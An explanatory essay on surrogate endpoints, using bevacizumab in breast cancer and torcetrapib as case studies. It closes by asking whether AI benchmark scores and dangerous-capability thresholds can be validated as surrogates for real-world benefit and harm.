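In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Bevacizumab in First-Line Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2020), Hey and colleagues pooled the trials in women starting treatment for metastatic disease. Across the eight trials that reported hazard ratios, the combined ratio was 0.72 for progression-free survival (0.65 to 0.79) and 0.90 for overall survival (0.80 to 1.01). They concluded that the FDA's decisions had followed the evidence as it developed. They also found too few trials to say whether progression-free survival predicts overall survival with this drug, and recommended running trials with endpoints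 that matter more directly to patients.

### Approval, withdrawal and the case for keeping the drug

In December 2007, the FDA's cancer drug advisers voted 5 to 4 against approving bevacizumab for breast cancer, partly because E2100 had shown no improvement in overall survival or symptoms. The agency nonetheless granted accelerated approval for use with paclitaxel on 22 February 2008, on condition that two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON-1, confirmed the benefit. Genentech had to show either a gain in progression-free survival about as large as E2100's or a gain in overall survival.

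The two trials showed neither, and on 20 July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the approval. The FDA proposed withdrawal that December. Genentech requested a hearing, which was the first completed for a drug with accelerated approval, according to *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011). After two days of testimony in June 2011, the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, and FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg ended the approval on 18 November 2011.

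One of Genentech's arguments for keeping the breast cancer approval was that its trials were too small to measure overall survival because the company had understood that the FDA would accept progression-free survival (Charpentier and Schwartz, 2011, *Bevacizumab in Metastatic Breast Cancer*). Pazdur replied that the agency had recommended overall survival as the endpoint for first-line treatment since 1999 and had never agreed beforehand to progression-free survival for these trials.

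Genentech also offered to restrict the drug to women with aggressive disease and few alternatives while it ran another trial, but no trial had shown that these women benefited more than others. Pink Sheet also published the argument that the FDA had fully approved other first-line drugs that slowed progression much less than bevacizumab did in E2100 and had no established survival gain. This was a fair complaint about consistency, but it assumed that the effect in E2100 was real.

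Many patients were certain that bevacizumab had saved them. About 17,000 women with breast cancer were taking it when the FDA proposed withdrawal, and some who testified at the hearing called themselves "super-responders". Some women may well have benefited more than average. But every woman in the trials who took bevacizumab also took chemotherapy, and some women do unusually well on chemotherapy alone, so nobody can tell from one patient's history which drug helped her. The testimony was also biased toward women who had done well. One speaker described women who had bled severely on the drug and said that "those people don't come to testify".

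The FDA's decision did not stop doctors from prescribing bevacizumab for breast cancer, because the drug remained on sale for other cancers. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American insurers follow, voted 24 to 0 to keep recommending it with paclitaxel. Vitry and colleagues note that 9 of the 27 members of the network's breast cancer panel received financial support from Genentech, though they don't know whether this affected the vote. Several European countries also kept the drug approved for breast cancer.

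### A small gain that trials could not detect

Overall survival is the time until progression plus the time from progression to death. Broglio and Berry (2009), in *Detecting an Overall Survival Benefit that Is Derived From Progression-Free Survival*, simulated trials in which a drug lengthened the median time to progression from 6 to 9 months but did not change survival after progression. Every month gained before progression is therefore a month of extra life, but whether a trial can detect the gain depends on how long patients live after progression.

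A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the risk of progression stays constant over time, and so does the risk of death after progression. The average length of each period is then its median divided by 0.69, and the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ, equals the average. Average PFS is 8.7 months without the drug and 13.0 with it, a gain of 4.3 months. Its standard deviation is about 11 months. If median survival after progression is 24 months, its standard deviation is about 35 months.

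When two periods are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The variance of PFS is about $11^2 = 121$, and the variance of OS is about

$$11^2 + 35^2 = 1{,}346.$$

The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so detecting the same 4.3-month difference takes about 11 times as many patients in OS as in PFS. Broglio and Berry's simulations gave a similar result, with a trial needing 280 patients to detect the difference in PFS and 2,440 to detect it in OS. When patients lived for a median of only 2 months after progression, 350 were enough to detect it in OS.

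In the bevacizumab trials, women with breast cancer lived for a median of 15.6 months after progression, according to *Efficacy and Safety Assessment of the Addition of Bevacizumab to Adjuvant Therapy*. Suppose bevacizumab lengthens median PFS from 8 to 10 months, which is about what the trials other than E2100 suggest, and all of that gain carries over into survival. The ratio of average survival times is a rough guide to the hazard ratio for death:

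$$\frac{11.5 + 22.5}{14.4 + 22.5} \approx 0.92.$$

A trial would need about 4,500 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hazard ratio for death of 0.92. E2100, AVADO and RIBBON-1 together had only 2,695 patients. Rossari, Metzger-Filho and colleagues (2012), in *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer*, pooled the three trials and found a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06). Both this result and the 0.90 found by Hey and colleagues are compatible with a true ratio of 0.92, and also with no effect.

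E2100 is the hardest trial to explain this way. If its gain in PFS had carried over in full to overall survival, the same calculation would give a hazard ratio for death of about 0.8 and roughly eight more months of median survival. The actual medians were 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.72 to 1.05, includes 0.8, but a simpler explanation is that E2100 overstated the gain in PFS.

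Later treatment with bevacizumab may also have hidden a survival benefit. Women in the control groups of AVADO and RIBBON-1 could take the drug after their cancer progressed, and about a third in AVADO and half in RIBBON-1 did. It seems to have some effect at that stage, because it lengthened median PFS by 2.1 months in RIBBON-2, a trial in women who had already had one round of chemotherapy for metastatic disease. If late treatment works nearly as well as early treatment, the two groups will live about equally long even though the drug helps both. This can't explain E2100, where control patients could not switch.

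Rossari and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of individual patient records from the three trials, in which 82 per cent of women on bevacizumab and 77 per cent of the others were alive after a year. The hazard ratio for death over the whole follow-up was 0.97. A small delay in death could produce this pattern, since survival in the two groups would differ early and then converge. But the one-year figure deserves less weight than the hazard ratio, because analysts can compare survival at many dates and one of them may look good by chance.

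### Did toxicity cancel the benefit?

Healthy blood vessels need VEGF too. It prompts their lining to release nitric oxide, which relaxes them, and it helps to maintain the kidney's filters and grow new vessels in healing wounds. Blocking VEGF should therefore raise blood pressure, let protein leak into the urine and slow healing, and bevacizumab does all three. Drugs that block VEGF's receptors, such as sunitinib, also raise blood pressure, which suggests that the harm comes from blocking the pathway and not from something peculiar to the antibody. These are on-target side effects, like the heart failure and fractures that rosiglitazone causes.

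Vitry and colleagues give the share of women with severe, life-threatening or fatal effects in E2100, AVADO and RIBBON-1 combined:

| | Chemotherapy alone (982 women) | With bevacizumab (1,679 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Any such effect | 23% | 37% |
| High blood pressure | 1.2% | 9% |
| Nerve damage | 7.1% | 10% |
| Fever with too few white blood cells | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Protein in the urine | 0% | 2.3% |
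| Clots in arteries, including strokes and heart attacks | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Bleeding | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Clots in veins | 3.8% | 2.8% |

About one in seven more women had a severe side effect with bevacizumab than without it. Some of these side effects, such as nerve damage, are typical of chemotherapy, and women whose cancer took longer to progress may have received more chemotherapy.

Deaths caused by bevacizumab are harder to count. Pazdur attributes the deaths of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of women in the trials to the drug. In E2100, treatment killed 1.7 per cent of women on bevacizumab and none on paclitaxel alone, but across the three trials the share was 1.8 per cent with or without bevacizumab. In 2011, Ranpura and colleagues pooled trials with 10,217 patients and found a higher risk of fatal side effects with bevacizumab (risk ratio 1.46, 1.09 to 1.94). Rossari and colleagues report a ratio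 of 0.69 (0.30 to 1.62) for breast cancer alone.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of Fatal Adverse Events Caused by Bevacizumab Therapy* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) covered 34 trials and found a risk ratio of 1.29 (1.05 to 1.57) for fatal adverse events. The risk differed between cancers by more than chance would easily explain, and was higher in lung, pancreatic, prostate and ovarian cancer. A lung tumour, for instance, can bleed into the airways, which is much less likely with a breast tumour.

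A hazard ratio of 0.92 would mean about 3 fewer deaths per 100 women by the time half the control group had died. To cancel that, toxicity would have to kill about 3 women in 100. The FDA's estimate is about 1 in 100, and the breast cancer data in the meta-analysis are compatible with no such deaths. Deaths from toxicity were therefore too few to hide a large benefit, though they could have cancelled perhaps a third of one this small.

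### How reliable is a date of progression?

The date a cancer progresses is less definite than a date of death because it depends on measurements and rules. Doctors usually record progression when the combined diameters of a patient's main tumours have grown at least 20 per cent from their smallest size, or when a new tumour appears. If they scan every nine weeks, a tumour that crosses the threshold a day after one scan counts as stable until the next. Patient Care Online's *Progression-Free Survival Called Unsteady Endpoint for Cancer Trials* reports a warning from Katherine Panageas and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, that results therefore depend on when and how often doctors check patients.

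About 80 per cent of the progressions in E2100, AVADO and RIBBON-1 were identified mainly from scans. In E2100, the women and their doctors knew who was taking bevacizumab, which could have influenced how the doctors read a borderline scan. The FDA therefore required an independent review by readers who did not know. The review found a larger benefit than the investigators had, with a hazard ratio of 0.48 instead of 0.60, so the doctors' bias did not create the effect. But data were incomplete for 10 per cent of patients, the researchers lost track of 34 per cent, and the reviewers did not judge progression consistently.

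AVADO and RIBBON-1 are better evidence that the delay was real, because they used a placebo and still found longer PFS. Some doctors may still have worked out which patients were on the drug from a sudden rise in blood pressure, though. The size of the delay also depends on the analysis. For the higher dose in AVADO, the FDA reports a gain of 0.9 months and a hazard ratio of 0.62, while Charpentier and Schwartz give the published figures as 2.0 months and 0.77.

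Bevacizumab might also change how tumours look on scans. Radiologists often find tumours by injecting a contrast dye, which leaks out of a tumour's abnormal vessels. By blocking VEGF, the drug makes these vessels less leaky, so a tumour can look smaller or fainter without losing any cancer cells. Doctors know this problem well from brain tumours, but it is unclear how much it affects breast cancer scans.

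A patient may not notice a delay in progression, even one that is measured accurately. Most women in the first-line trials had few or no symptoms when they joined, and the investigators did not record which later symptoms came from progression. Genentech therefore had no good evidence that slower growth postponed pain or breathlessness. A Cochrane review that MDedge reported on found no improvement in quality of life. A woman might still value a few more months before a scan shows progression, but she would have to weigh them against a higher risk of severe side effects.

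### Does the cancer spread faster afterwards?

Some researchers have suggested that blocking VEGF slows tumours at first and then makes the cancer more aggressive. The surviving cells, short of oxygen, might become more likely to invade other tissues, or vessels might regrow quickly once treatment stops. In 2009, John Ebos, Robert Kerbel and colleagues gave mice a short course of sunitinib and injected human breast cancer cells into their blood. The treated mice developed metastases faster and died sooner than untreated mice. The same drug slowed the growth of established tumours, so a surrogate that measured only the main tumour would have missed the harm.

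Median survival times don't settle whether something similar happens in patients. In E2100, median OS minus median PFS was about 19 months on paclitaxel alone and 15 months with bevacizumab, which could mean that women on the drug died sooner once their cancer had progressed. But the difference between two medians isn't the median time after progression, and it would also have been smaller with bevacizumab if the drug had merely postponed the date on which doctors recorded progression. In the part of RIBBON-1 that used capecitabine, bevacizumab added 2.9 months to both medians, so the difference between them was the same with and without the drug.

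David Miles and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2011. They pooled five placebo-controlled trials with about 4,200 patients who had breast, bowel, kidney or pancreatic cancer. After stopping treatment, patients who had taken bevacizumab did not get worse or die sooner than those who had taken the placebo. This makes a large rebound unlikely, but it can't exclude a small effect or one limited to a few patients. The comparison is also less reliable than a randomised one, because people stop treatment for many reasons. The mouse experiment also used a different drug, which blocks several receptors besides those for VEGF.

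### Why torcetrapib is stronger evidence of a hidden harm

More patients died on torcetrapib than on placebo, but the breast cancer trials of bevacizumab show no such increase. Their pooled hazard ratios for death are slightly below 1. Progression-free survival does not measure most of bevacizumab's harms, but doctors already knew about them, and they appeared in the trials' safety data.

Delaying breast cancer's progression by two months should produce a hazard ratio for death close to 0.92, and the data are compatible with that. Unlike with torcetrapib, then, there is no large missing benefit to explain. In Fleming and DeMets's scheme, bevacizumab has a modest type D harm, and it may also be a type B failure, because cancer can kill in ways that don't depend on new blood vessels.

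### Other cancers, and what the FDA asks for now

Bevacizumab lengthens life in some cancers. A lung cancer trial with 878 patients, *Paclitaxel-carboplatin alone or with bevacizumab for non-small-cell lung cancer* (2006), found a median survival of 12.3 months with the drug and 10.3 without it. *The Impact of Bevacizumab (Avastin) on Survival in Metastatic Solid Tumors* combined 19 trials with 11,422 patients and found a hazard ratio of 0.89 for death (0.84 to 0.93) and 0.71 for progression or death. These ratios are almost the same as Hey and colleagues' figures for breast cancer, 0.90 and 0.72. The drug may therefore have a similar effect in breast cancer, but there is too little breast cancer data to confirm it.

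Lung cancer patients also live for less time after progression, a median of 9.2 months in the bevacizumab trials, so extra time before progression is easier to detect in their overall survival. They lived longer on average even though the drug multiplied their risk of fatal bleeding in the lungs by more than five (1.26 to 25.26). When the FDA withdrew the drug's approval for breast cancer, it kept the approvals for colon, lung, kidney and brain cancer.

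The FDA continued to accept PFS in breast cancer. *Same Data; Different Interpretations* points out that within four years the agency had approved two more drugs, everolimus and palbociclib, that lengthened PFS by 4.1 and 5.4 months without a demonstrated gain in survival. The agency has since paid closer attention to deaths, partly because several PI3K inhibitors, a class of blood cancer drugs, had lengthened PFS while deaths appeared to rise. Its advisers reviewed the problem in 2022.

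In August 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on survival data in cancer trials. The agency prefers OS as the main endpoint when it is feasible to measure. Even when a company uses PFS instead, the agency wants it to collect survival data in every randomised trial and to plan in advance how it will check for harm.

This policy avoids part of Broglio and Berry's objection, because companies only have to look for signs that a drug shortens life, not prove that it lengthens it. But ruling out harm also takes many deaths. By the formula behind the FDA's old rule for diabetes drugs, a company would need about 610 deaths to be fairly sure of ruling out a 30 per cent increase in the death rate. In a trial the size of E2100, that means following the women until more than four in five have died.

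## Could these failures have been seen before the outcome trials?

All three drugs showed some warning signs early on. In 2000, European regulators barred rosiglitazone for patients with heart failure, years before extra cases of heart failure appeared in RECORD. In bevacizumab's first breast cancer trial, tumours shrank but neither PFS nor survival improved. Before ILLUMINATE stopped, doctors knew that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but by the usual calculations the rise was too small to cancel the expected benefit.

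### The rise in blood pressure

ILLUMINATE recruited patients between August 2004 and December 2005. On 15 November 2005, with recruitment nearly finished, Pfizer announced the results of a phase 2 trial of almost 500 people. Patients who took 60 mg of torcetrapib with atorvastatin had a systolic blood pressure about 2 mm Hg higher, and Pfizer said its phase 3 trials would define the effect further.

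In FDAnews' *PFIZER UPDATES PRELIMINARY RESULTS OF CHOLESTEROL TRIALS*, published on 1 November 2006, Pfizer's chief medical officer, Joseph Feczko, said that torcetrapib raised blood pressure in phase 3 by an average of about 1 mm Hg more than the 2 to 3 mm Hg seen in phase 2. He believed that this would "not alter the favorable clinical profile" of the drug. Michael Lascelles, a blogger quoted in FDAnews' *Pharma Blog Watch*, replied that a rise of 3 to 4 mm Hg across a population means 20 per cent more deaths from stroke and 12 per cent more from coronary heart disease.

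Lascelles was right about blood pressure, but Feczko's view was reasonable if one believed in HDL cholesterol. Its correlation with heart disease implied a fall of more than 40 per cent in events, which would easily have outweighed 12 per cent more coronary deaths. Pearson (2006) reports in *Why did a promising heart drug fail?* that many researchers expected the benefits to offset the rise in blood pressure. One lipid specialist told her that he knew of "no red flags".

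The better clue was that other companies working on CETP had not seen similar rises, as BioCentury's *Under pressure* noted in mid-November 2006. This suggested that torcetrapib was acting on something besides CETP. A fairly simple experiment could have followed this up. *Safety and tolerability of dalcetrapib* reports that torcetrapib raised aldosterone production in the laboratory and dalcetrapib did not. But someone first had to suspect the adrenal glands, and researchers published that link only after ILLUMINATE had ended.

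Genetic evidence had also given researchers a reason to question torcetrapib's expected benefit, but not to expect deaths. In 1996, a study found more coronary heart disease in Japanese-American men with a defective CETP gene, although these men had higher HDL cholesterol. Alan Tall, the study's senior author, said in *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) that later studies showed no clear increase or decrease in heart disease.

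On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib would be "one of the most important compounds of our generation". He could not have known about the deaths, because only the independent safety board could compare the two groups. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that the board had let the trial continue after its quarterly review in late October. The board's rule was to act if the difference in deaths reached a P value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in one trial in a hundred. The difference on 1 December only just met that threshold.

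### Scans of the arteries

Alongside ILLUMINATE, Pfizer ran three smaller trials that used ultrasound to measure atherosclerosis directly. In ILLUSTRATE, doctors passed an ultrasound probe into a coronary artery and measured how much of its volume was plaque. In RADIANCE 1 and RADIANCE 2, they measured the thickness of the carotid artery walls in the neck. In all three trials, patients took atorvastatin with either 60 mg of torcetrapib or a placebo for about two years.

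Most of the figures below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management Using Coronary Ultrasound* (2010) and its two summaries of the RADIANCE trials, both titled *Rating Atherosclerotic Disease Change by Imaging With a New CETP Inhibitor* (2010).

| | ILLUSTRATE | RADIANCE 1 | RADIANCE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,188 with coronary disease | 904 with inherited high cholesterol | 752 with high LDL cholesterol and triglycerides |
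| Final HDL cholesterol, torcetrapib and control | 72 and 44 mg/dL | 82 and 52 mg/dL | 77 and 47 mg/dL |
| Extra systolic pressure on torcetrapib | 4.6 mm Hg | 2.8 mm Hg | 5.4 mm Hg |
| Main measure | Change in plaque, as a share of artery volume | Thickening of the carotid wall per year | Thickening of the carotid wall per year |
| Torcetrapib | +0.12 points | 0.0053 mm | 0.025 mm |
| Control | +0.19 points | 0.0047 mm | 0.030 mm |
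| P value | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The main measure did not differ between the groups in any of the trials. John Kastelein, who presented the RADIANCE 1 results, described them as flat, according to MDedge's *Torcetrapib Fails to Halt Atherosclerosis*. The secondary measures were inconsistent. In ILLUSTRATE, total plaque volume shrank slightly more on torcetrapib (by 9.4 cubic millimetres, compared with 6.3 without it). In RADIANCE 1, one section of the carotid wall thickened on torcetrapib and thinned without it.

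These results came too late to protect anyone in ILLUMINATE. When that trial stopped, ILLUSTRATE had finished collecting data, but its leader, Steven Nissen, did not expect results until January, according to Patient Care's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*. He and Kastelein presented their findings in March 2007.

Earlier plaque scans would have suggested that torcetrapib was useless, but not that it was dangerous. Plaque is a surrogate too, and a drug can cause a heart attack without adding plaque, for example by making blood more likely to clot. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports that in ILLUSTRATE, plaque shrank more in the quarter of patients whose HDL cholesterol rose most. This might even have encouraged developers hoping for a benefit to try a higher dose, although the investigators did not randomise patients to a large or small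 rise.

The imaging trials contained one sign of harm. In RADIANCE 1, 5.3 per cent of patients on torcetrapib (about 24 people) had a serious cardiovascular event, compared with 2.4 per cent (about 11) of those not taking it. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in forty. But in RADIANCE 2 the numbers were 17 and 13, according to the American College of Cardiology, and ILLUSTRATE had 14 deaths in total. These trials were large enough to compare artery walls but too small to reliably detect a 25 per cent increase in heart attacks.

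### A protein test on stored blood

Pfizer had frozen blood samples from ILLUMINATE's patients, taken before treatment and after three months. Williams, Murthy and DeLisle (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, used them to check whether the harm was already visible at three months. They selected patients who later died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, and matched each with a similar patient in the same treatment group who had none of these. After quality checks, they had samples from 249 patients on torcetrapib and 223 on atorvastatin alone.

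An assay that uses short pieces of modified DNA, each of which binds to one protein, reliably measured 986 proteins. Over three months, 200 of these changed significantly on torcetrapib, compared with 18 on atorvastatin alone. Some are involved in making or releasing aldosterone. More surprisingly, eight of the ten most affected biological pathways involve immunity or inflammation. This might help explain the extra deaths from infection and cancer, but a change in protein levels doesn't show that patients' immune defences were weaker.

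Williams and colleagues also calculated a risk score from nine of the proteins, using a formula developed in other heart patients without changing it. The estimated risk of an event within 550 days rose by 0.65 percentage points on torcetrapib and fell by 0.43 on atorvastatin alone, a difference of 1.08 points (P = 0.0004). In the full trial, torcetrapib increased the rate of major cardiovascular events by 1.2 percentage points.

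The team then calculated the same patients' Framingham risk scores, using a standard formula based on conventional measurements including blood pressure and cholesterol, and got the opposite result. The estimated risk fell from 6.1 to 4.6 per cent on torcetrapib but hardly changed on atorvastatin alone (6.1 and 6.2 per cent). The formula included the rise in blood pressure, but the improvement in cholesterol outweighed it. A careful doctor in 2006 who weighed torcetrapib's known effects in the usual way would therefore have concluded that the drug was helping.

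Measuring blood pressure more closely would not have identified the patients in danger either. Shortly after the trial stopped, Nissen told Patient Care that the deaths and heart attacks might have occurred in people whose pressure had risen by 10 or 15 mm Hg. But among the patients with stored samples, the median rise on torcetrapib was 4.5 mm Hg in those who stayed free of events and 0.25 mm Hg in those who later had one. As with the deaths in the full trial, weak hearts may explain this pattern, so it does not mean that the rise was harmless.

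The protein result is impressive, but there are several reasons to discount it:

- **It is retrospective.** The nine-protein score dates from 2016, ten years after ILLUMINATE stopped. The team could also choose which failed drug to study.
- **The close match with the trial is partly an accident of sampling.** About half the selected patients went on to have an event, compared with about 6 per cent in the whole trial. The drug worsened the score by 1.55 points in patients who later had an event and by 0.52 in the others. Weighting these figures to resemble the whole trial gives a difference of about 0.6 points, half of what the trial found. Selecting patients by what happened to them later also undoes part of the randomisation.
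- **Some of the difference comes from the control group.** Its score improved, perhaps because doctors had recently raised many patients' doses of atorvastatin.
- **Several authors had a stake in the result.** Four of the nine, including the first author, worked for SomaLogic, which makes the assay and paid for the analysis. Two more worked for Pfizer. University researchers repeated the main statistical analyses.

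*Utilization of Proteomic Measures for Early Detection of Drug Benefits* (Chadwick, Berry and colleagues, 2025) applied similar tests to four trials of other drugs. Exenatide, a GLP-1 drug for diabetes, improved the cardiovascular risk score within a year in about 3,600 patients. Empagliflozin's effects on the heart and kidneys were visible within 36 weeks in about 100 patients, though the heart result was borderline (P = 0.06). Anthracycline chemotherapy, which is known to damage the heart, worsened the scores after one cycle. Two arthritis drugs improved the scores within 85 days, but that trial had no untreated group, so other changes over that time could have contributed.

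The score moved in the right direction for the drugs whose effects on the heart were already known. That makes the study a weaker test than it may seem, because the difficult case is a drug that looks beneficial but isn't. Evacetrapib and dalcetrapib would be ideal test cases. A reliable score should barely move on either drug and should improve slightly on anacetrapib. Williams and colleagues proposed this comparison.

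The same group has since built a larger score from 27 proteins and tested it in 11,609 people whose data had not been used to build it. Williams, Ostroff and colleagues (2022), in *A proteomic surrogate for cardiovascular outcomes*, suggest that it could become a "universal" surrogate. It separates high-risk from low-risk patients considerably better than conventional measurements do. But HDL cholesterol also predicted which patients would have heart attacks, so separating patients by risk does not by itself show that a score will work as a surrogate.

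### Comparing effects across many trials

Researchers can test a surrogate more directly by collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical outcome. They plot each trial as a point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If larger effects on the surrogate reliably go with larger effects on the outcome, the points lie close to a line. The surrogate then has trial-level surrogacy, and researchers can use the line to predict a drug's effect on the outcome from a new trial that measures only the surrogate. Each point comes from a randomised comparison, so the plot avoids the main weakness of correlations among patients.

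For PFS and OS, the line is usually

$$\ln(\text{HR}_{\text{OS}}) = a + b\,\ln(\text{HR}_{\text{PFS}}),$$

where HR is the hazard ratio. The logarithm places a halved risk and a doubled risk equally far from no effect. Researchers then calculate $R^2$, the share of the variation in OS effects between trials that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the effect on PFS gives no information about the effect on OS.

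A prediction from the line also has a margin of error. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which the entire 95 per cent prediction interval lies on the side of benefit. Suppose $a$ is 0, $b$ is 0.5 and the margin is ±0.15 on the logarithmic scale. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for PFS would have a predicted ratio of 0.89 for OS, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.04, so it might not lengthen life. The interval excludes 1 only if the ratio for PFS is below 0.74, so the threshold is 0.74.

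The five comparisons from bevacizumab's breast cancer trials show how hard it is to meet this standard. A simple line fitted to their hazard ratios for PFS and OS has a slope of 0.21 and an $R^2$ of about 0.25, so effects on PFS account for only about a quarter of the variation in effects on OS. There is no threshold, because five points leave the slope so uncertain that the prediction interval for the OS hazard ratio includes 1 however much the drug improves PFS.

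This does not show that PFS is a poor surrogate in breast cancer, because the OS ratios vary by about as much as chance alone would produce if the true effect were the same in every trial. There may be no real variation for the line to explain. Statisticians can allow for the uncertainty in each point, but they still need many trials with many deaths, preferably of drugs that range from useless to very effective. Validating a surrogate therefore requires the large, slow trials that the surrogate is supposed to replace, so it saves time only if the result applies to later drugs.

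### Validation does not always carry over to new drugs

DeMets and colleagues regard blood pressure as a validated surrogate for drugs that lower it. They also cite fluorouracil-based chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, where the effect on death or recurrence predicts the effect on survival. But they warn that validation applies to a particular drug or class, and may not extend even to another drug in the same class.

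Part of the evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint comes from low-dose diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more salt and water. In the SHEP trial (1991), treatment that started with a low dose of the diuretic chlorthalidone reduced strokes by 36 per cent in older people with high systolic pressure. The ALLHAT trial later compared chlorthalidone with newer drugs, including doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels. Patients on doxazosin had twice as much heart failure as those on chlorthalidone, though their systolic pressure was only about 3 mm Hg higher, a difference that would normally mean perhaps 10 per cent more heart failure. The investigators stopped the doxazosin part of the trial in 2000.

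The rest of ALLHAT, which reported in 2002, found a similar but smaller discrepancy. The calcium-channel blocker amlodipine kept systolic pressure within 1 mm Hg of the level on chlorthalidone, but patients taking it had 38 per cent more heart failure. Rates of coronary heart disease were about the same on both drugs. Blood pressure was therefore a good guide to how the two drugs compared on heart attacks, but not on heart failure.

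Diuretics remove fluid, which helps to prevent heart failure whether or not blood pressure falls. A line fitted to diuretic trials to predict heart failure from the fall in blood pressure includes this effect, so it predicts too much benefit for a drug that lowers pressure without removing fluid. It can also predict too little benefit, as with SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood pressure by a few mm Hg but prevent more heart failure than that would suggest.

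New cancer drugs raise the same problem. Checkpoint inhibitors help immune cells attack tumours, while chemotherapy kills dividing cells directly. DeMets and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 randomised phase 2 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, in which the correlation between effects on PFS and on OS was 0.42 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81), giving an $R^2$ of about 0.18. For tumour shrinkage the correlation was 0.57, giving an $R^2$ of about 0.32. One likely reason for the weak correlation between PFS and OS is that PFS doesn't capture the drugs' longer-term effects, so it may understate their benefit (type C).

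There were no earlier outcome trials of CETP inhibitors to compare with torcetrapib. Researchers could have extrapolated from statin trials, which support LDL cholesterol as a surrogate, but they would have predicted that torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks. Statin data could not include torcetrapib's effect on the adrenal glands.

### What Pfizer could have learned sooner

Wider measurement helps most when researchers already know how a drug might cause harm. If Pfizer had tested torcetrapib on adrenal cells, or measured aldosterone in its phase 2 patients, it might have found the drug's effect on the hormone before thousands of people enrolled in ILLUMINATE. It could then have tried to make a CETP inhibitor without that effect, as other companies did. The test is cheap, and now that researchers know about the problem, anyone developing a similar drug has good reason to run it.

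A broad protein screen might also detect a harm that nobody has thought of. The immune changes on torcetrapib are the best evidence for this, because no one was looking for them. The screen might also give a much earlier warning. Half of ILLUMINATE's patients had been taking their pills for three months by about September 2005, more than a year before the safety board stopped the trial. If a reliable score had existed then, the board might have prevented many of the 31 extra deaths.

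But a score that predicts harm is useful only if it rarely does so for good drugs. Many drugs change the levels of many proteins, and nobody yet knows how often the scores would wrongly predict harm. Finding out requires outcome trials of drugs with different mechanisms, including some drugs that fail. Until then, researchers have good reason to examine a drug more closely if its score predicts harm, but little reason to skip the outcome trial because of a favorable score.

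An outcome trial can detect harm without anyone knowing its cause. ILLUMINATE's safety board could see that too many patients were dying without understanding aldosterone's role or explaining the deaths from cancer and infection. The trial also measured the net effect of everything torcetrapib did. Combining separate measurements could give that result only with a reliable estimate of how much each one matters.

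Without the ILLUMINATE trial, torcetrapib might have reached the market. Pfizer planned to apply for approval in late 2007, according to Pink Sheet, but *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that ILLUMINATE was not due to finish until 2009. The application would have rested largely on cholesterol measurements and artery scans. At the rate seen in ILLUMINATE, there would have been about 4,000 extra deaths among a million people taking the drug for eighteen months.

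## Can an AI capability score be tested as a surrogate?

Companies can test whether a capability score predicts ordinary benefits by changing a product many times and measuring what its users do. This method doesn't work for catastrophic harm, because there are no outcomes to compare the scores with.

A capability score is an AI system's result on a test of what it can do, often a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. If the score is the surrogate, the intervention is a new model or a change to an existing one, and the outcome is the benefit or harm that results from its use. The counterpart of a drug trial is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns some users to the new version and the rest to the old one.

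People take a high score to mean that a model will help people, for example when a hospital chooses a model because it does well on medical exam questions. They also take a low score on a dangerous task as reassurance that the model can't cause the related harm.

There is little evidence that AI systems perform as well in practice as their high scores suggest. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, as measures of what they are meant to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 deployment cases that illustrate the gap between scores and real-world behaviour, though these cases can't show how common it is.

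### Low scores as reassurance

Developers of the most capable models have safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one would trigger. If tests indicate that a model is below a threshold, the developer can rely on that low score to release it without the extra safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for instance, it can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold instead depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the same model could reach one company's threshold but not the other's. Anthropic had never settled its cyber threshold, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

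A good argument supports this. If a harm requires a step that a model can't help with, the model can't cause the harm by that route, whatever its users want and whatever it tends to do when free to act (its propensity). In the same way, a drug that can't bind to a receptor can't hurt anyone through that receptor. The company therefore doesn't need to show that scores correlate with harm.

The argument works only if testers have found everything the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model can therefore have a capability and still fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability,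 and most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often have limited access to the model and little time.

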